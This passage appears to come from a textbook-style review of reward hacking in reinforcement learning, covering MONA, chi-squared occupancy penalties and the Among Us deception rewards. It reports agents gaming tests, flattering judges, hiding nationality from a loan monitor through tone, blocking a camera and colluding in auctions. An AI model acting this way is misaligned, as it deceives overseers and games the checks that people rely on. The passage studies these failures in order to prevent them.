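The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said and asked unnecessary questions. They sometimes put alternative replies in parentheses, which gave the judge more chances to find a match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. However, Gandhi and colleagues had not used Claude for training, and a model trained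 against it might have learned to exploit different weaknesses.

They had checked their judge beforehand. Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at more than 0.5 on both criteria, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. But two correlations of 0.5 do not guarantee that the small judge's scores correlate positively with human ratings. Even a direct comparison with human ratings would have covered only the kinds of replies that existed before training.

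The last two methods in the table avoid a judge by using the real reply as the target. They also did well in the human comparison, which matters because they were trained only to improve log-probability. A negotiator trained this way could sound human, but it would also learn to bargain like the people in its data. Training it to bargain better than they do requires a measure of success, which brings back the problem of choosing a reward.

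### Rewarding a change in someone's beliefs

In some games, a trainer can measure the effect of a message without a judge. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game based on *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates with tasks to complete, but one is an impostor who secretly eliminates crewmates. The survivors discuss who the impostor is and vote on whom to expel.

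To credit individual remarks, the researchers trained crewmates to predict the impostor from the discussion, using the true identity as the target. They then rewarded a crewmate's message by how much it improved the others' predictions:

reward = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. Suppose three listeners give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. After one player reports seeing the impostor near a body, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, or 1.5 in total. The message earns 0.6 immediately. A message that turned the listeners against an innocent player would earn a negative reward.

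Training with these signals doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents learned to accuse suspects and give evidence.

The reward resembles the change in a potential, B. As long as the same crewmates are alive, misleading the group and then correcting it gains nothing overall. Individual speakers can still get undeserved credit. If one player confuses everyone and another restores their earlier beliefs, the second earns a reward even though the group has learned nothing.

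More seriously, the reward depends on whether listeners move towards the truth, not on whether the message is true. A crewmate who has correctly guessed the impostor could invent a sighting and still earn the full 0.6. For an impostor, reversing the sign of the reward would directly train deception. A lie that lowered the total from 1.5 to 0.9 would earn 0.6 at once, so the impostor would learn which lies work much sooner than it would from wins and losses. A seller rewarded for raising a buyer's estimate of a product's value would have the same incentive to deceive.

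Listeners who keep learning would learn to discount common lies, but people outside the training would not have had that practice. In a simulated game, the trainer has a better safeguard because the software records where every player was. It can check a claimed sighting against that record and penalise a false one even when the accusation is correct.

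## Restricting the reward horizon and the change in policy

A trainer can penalise a false sighting only if they think to check for one. Two other remedies can work even against hacks that nobody has thought of. One stops later rewards from counting towards the earlier moves that made them possible. The other keeps the trained policy close to one that people already trust. Both can also stop a program from learning some kinds of good play.

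### How credit makes a long hack possible

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) defines *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired, high-return strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Its simplest example, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 16-square grid where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

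Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and earns 0.95, while the hack takes 15 steps and earns 1.85. Blocking the camera uses up steps and earns nothing in itself, so the agent will learn to do it only if training credits those steps with later reward. Good credit assignment helps a program discover deep plans, including hacks of this kind.

### A short horizon and an overseer

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. It changes the quantity that the agent maximises when it chooses an action *a* in state *s*:

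- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards
- Myopic learning: r(s, a)
- MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Myopic learning means setting the discount γ to 0. On the grid, a purely myopic agent would push a box that was already next to the hole, but would have no reason to fetch one from further away. The approval, an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, gives the agent a reason to do so. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a formula, and can take a long time or ask the agent to explain itself, but it must judge the action without seeing its results.

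In the grid experiment, the approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box. Suppose a step towards the nearest box leaves four more steps to the goal, while a step towards blocking the camera leaves six. The step towards the box gets an approval of 0.96, and the step towards blocking the camera gets 0.94 simply because it is a detour, so the agent heads for the box.

MONA uses one-step credit, or λ = 0, with the overseer's approval in place of a value function learned from results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the immediate state, reward and approval, but no later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer at that step.

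### Three experiments

In the first two experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash acted in two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward also counted towards the first step.

In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered different cases. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

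Suppose a varied set of tests gets full marks, worth 0.1, and the program passes 80% of them. Ignoring length, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Ten copies of one easy test also get full marks, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing with the whole total, so it favors the easy tests. MONA credits the test-writing with 0.1 in both cases.

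After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on better tests that the researchers had held back. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored.

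The second task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that revealed nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

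The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor found almost nothing wrong. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants, who were rejected in the data, in gloomier terms than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. Pressure from the monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone.

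In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, a neural network policy given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. When the team started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, the policy learned to stop blocking it, so MONA's success does not depend on the policy never trying the hack.

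They also tested horizons between one step and the whole episode. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but the hack returned once the horizon was long enough. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could use a longer horizon safely. A designer who doesn't know what the hack looks like cannot calculate the longest safe horizon.

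### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, much as negotiators learn to exploit a fixed seller.

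This excludes many convenient sources of turn-level credit. The Freeciv judge, for instance, learned from the results of replayed games, so its ratings would not qualify as approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real result and calculates credit from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

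### Replication and objections

There is little independent evidence for MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reran the version without a neural network, but took the percentages above from data the original team released. Heath's new experiment replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have lacked the skill to hack the reward.

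Heath's overseer also scored each action by its predicted chance of leading to intended behaviour minus its predicted chance of leading to a hack. Training the overseer required labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main advantage is that nobody has to recognise the hack.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. Some of their agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to every test, and only the length penalty kept this from increasing their reward. They also take seriously Richard Ngo's earlier argument against myopic training, that a capable model might have goals of its own and plan across steps to reach them, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

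A commenter on the post objected that long training would produce actions that impress the overseer and accomplish nothing. One reply was that an overseer who approves a wrong click can approve going back on the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. This reply is reasonable for booking a restaurant table but less reassuring in chess, where a player cannot take back a blunder.

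### A gambit

A *gambit* in chess gives up material, usually a pawn, early in the game for an advantage later. Suppose a program wins half its games after a quiet move and 60% after a gambit that leads to a strong attack ten moves later. By the earlier calculation, about 200 games with each move would be enough to make this difference statistically significant. An ordinary learner can therefore discover the gambit from results, even if nobody can explain why it works.

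A myopic learner gets no reward until the game ends, so here its choice depends on approval alone. An overseer who mostly counts pieces might give the quiet move an approval score of 0.50 and the gambit 0.42. The learner will avoid the gambit, no matter how many games the gambit would have won. If the overseer sees part of the attack and gives the gambit 0.54, the learner will play it, so the overseer only has to rank the two moves correctly.

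The gambit and the blocked camera both involve accepting a small loss now for a larger reward later. MONA has no way to distinguish them, so an agent trained with it learns neither unless the overseer sees the benefit. In chess this restriction gains nothing, because the reward for winning is already correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. They do not recommend the method for today's systems.

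The agent can still play better than the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA policy does at least as well as the overseer from every position if the approval for each move equals the result the overseer could expect by playing on from the next position. This is because the policy picks the best next move each time. But an overseer who could not conduct the attack would expect a poor result from the gambit, and would be right to reject it under this kind of approval. To approve it, the overseer must predict how the agent will play on. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval based on such predictions to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out.

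Updating the overseer's estimates from the agent's results and repeating the process would remove the ceiling. But this is *policy iteration*, a standard form of reinforcement learning, so the real results would again shape the agent's strategy. Lengthening the horizon to ten moves is a compromise. The overseer would then only need to recognise a winning attack once it was on the board, but the agent could also learn any hack that works within ten moves.

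### Solvers and sellers

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy when the overseer is perfect. The solvers in CAST come close to being perfect overseers. For Rush Hour, the solver looks up the exact distance to the solution in a table. In Sokoban, a push that moves a box away from its target but shortens the remaining solution immediately gets full credit.

CAST is not myopic, because it also credits every turn with the final result. Wang and colleagues show that this lets the trained model outperform a solver that is only approximately correct. But it also means that CAST would not protect against a multi-step hack of the final reward. Its puzzles have an exact test for success, so that protection isn't needed.

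In haggling, an overseer has to predict another party's reactions. In the earlier example, opening at $10 earned the cologne buyer 0.79 if the seller stayed and nothing otherwise, while a cautious opening always earned 0.40. If 70% of sellers would stay, the low opening earns about 0.55 on average. An overseer who believes that only 40% would stay values the low opening at 0.32 and approves the cautious one instead. The myopic buyer then never finds out that it earns about 0.15 less per negotiation than it would by opening low.

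MONA also would not have prevented the buyer's false claim that it could go no higher than $30. The seller accepted immediately, so the reward arrived in the same step as the lie. An overseer would have had to spot the lie and penalize it. Under MONA, however, a lie told several turns before the deal would get no credit for the price.

Farquhar and colleagues tested one task with two competing agents, a series of auctions in which each agent, when it won, earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. Suppose the limits are 10 and 6 in one auction and the reverse in the next. If the agents compete, the winner pays about 6, so each gains about 4 over the two auctions. If they take turns winning for a penny, each gains 9.99 at the seller's expense.

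The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to discover this collusion and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents did explore collusive schemes, including one in which an agent opened at 0.0001 if its limit was above average and at 0.01 if it was below. But agents trained with either method settled on bidding up to their limits, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The team blames the training setup and calls the result inconclusive.

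### Staying near a reference policy

The second remedy leaves the horizon alone and penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. These frequencies, which give less weight to later steps, form the policy's *occupancy measure* μ. The difference between two policies is then the chi-squared divergence:

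χ² = average of (μ_π / μ_base − 1) over the states and actions that π visits

If a state and action become 100 times as common, the ratio in this average is 100. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 4.6, so χ² penalizes unusual behavior much more heavily.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy, then

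(change in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(change in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

One example is the buyer whose proxy was the share of dialogues ending in a deal. Under the base policy, four outcomes were equally common: a deal at $35, a deal at $40, a deal at $45, and no deal. The value of *r* was 0.77. The three policies below always make a deal, so each raises the proxy by 0.25.

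| Buyer's policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $35, $40 or $45 equally often | 0.33 | At least +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Always pays $45 | 3 | At least −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Always pays $48 | Infinite | None | −0.28 |

These policies receive the same proxy reward but different penalties. The base policy never paid $48, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a buyer that does. The theorem shows that any policy with a positive guarantee is an improvement, but not that such a policy exists.

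### Small changes over a long game

In that example each negotiation counts as a single action, so penalties on actions and on states are the same. In a long game the two penalties can differ greatly. Suppose an army in a war game advances or withdraws one square on each of 400 turns. The reference policy chooses each move with probability 0.5, and the army usually finishes within about 20 squares of its starting line. One trained policy advances with probability 0.55 on every turn. Another moves the army back towards its starting line with probability 0.55 whenever the army is away from that line.

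| Policy | KL divergence of actions, per turn | Average final position | χ² for the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans forward | 0.005 | 40 squares ahead | About 53 |
| Leans towards the start | Just under 0.005 | About 5 squares away | Under 2 |

The action penalty is nearly the same for both policies, although one takes the army deep into unfamiliar territory and the other keeps it near home. A weight high enough to prevent the drift would also suppress the harmless change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee like the one above.

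In their glucose simulator, a less artificial case, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. One policy had action probabilities similar to the base policy's and gave slightly less insulin, but over time it pushed the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Experiments with the two penalties

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate the ratio of state and action frequencies under the new policy to those under the base policy, then subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with this ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better,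 and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

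The χ² penalty did better than the action penalty in all four environments. The difference was largest for glucose, where the action penalty could only keep the policy near its starting point. In the pandemic simulator, both penalties did much worse than training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in a fifth environment, where a language model answers single prompts. A χ² penalty scored 16.94 there, the usual KL penalty 16.81, and the base policy 16.37.

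Penalising changes in states but not actions was less reliable. In traffic, the χ² version reached only −2.18, barely better than the base policy, and the KL version varied greatly between runs. Choosing the best weight also requires the true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights. None of their environments was a board game or a negotiation.

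A state penalty would probably discourage the chess gambit too. If the reference policy reaches the attacking positions in one game in 1,000 and the trained policy reaches them in half its games, the ratio is 500. The penalty discourages the gambit because the reference policy rarely plays it, whereas MONA rejects it when the overseer does not understand it. Farquhar and colleagues criticise such penalties because distance from a reference policy is a poor indicator of whether an action is dangerous or hard to supervise.

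### Which fault each remedy addresses

MONA is designed for cases where the reward is wrong, and it helps when the hack takes several steps and the overseer would not approve the first of them. A penalty for leaving the reference policy also covers single-step hacks, provided that the reference policy seldom uses them. It does little about bad behaviour already present in the reference policy, such as making the false claims found in human bargaining data. If a monitor can recognise the hack, designers can intervene more directly, by penalising the attempts it flags or leaving them out of training. *Steering RL Training* compared these two options in programming tasks. Penalties prevented more hacking, but they did more damage to the model's programming when the monitor was inaccurate. Those tasks had no opponent and only one turn, so the result may not carry over to games.

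MONA is the wrong choice when the problem is an inaccurate value estimate. With λ = 0, the overseer's errors directly affect the credit for each move, and MONA by design excludes the final results that would correct them. A KL penalty is more useful here. In Ataraxos, search made the program weaker without the penalty and stronger with it.

Training with a narrow set of partners is a different problem, because the policy can learn offers that work only on them. An overseer who knows how other sellers behave could mark down such offers, but MONA does not supply that knowledge. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy help if that policy is learned from the intended partners' play, as Diplodocus's was from human games. They protect less well against a hostile opponent, such as KataGo's ring-building adversary, which also influences which states the game reaches. Training against more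 varied opponents addresses that weakness more directly.
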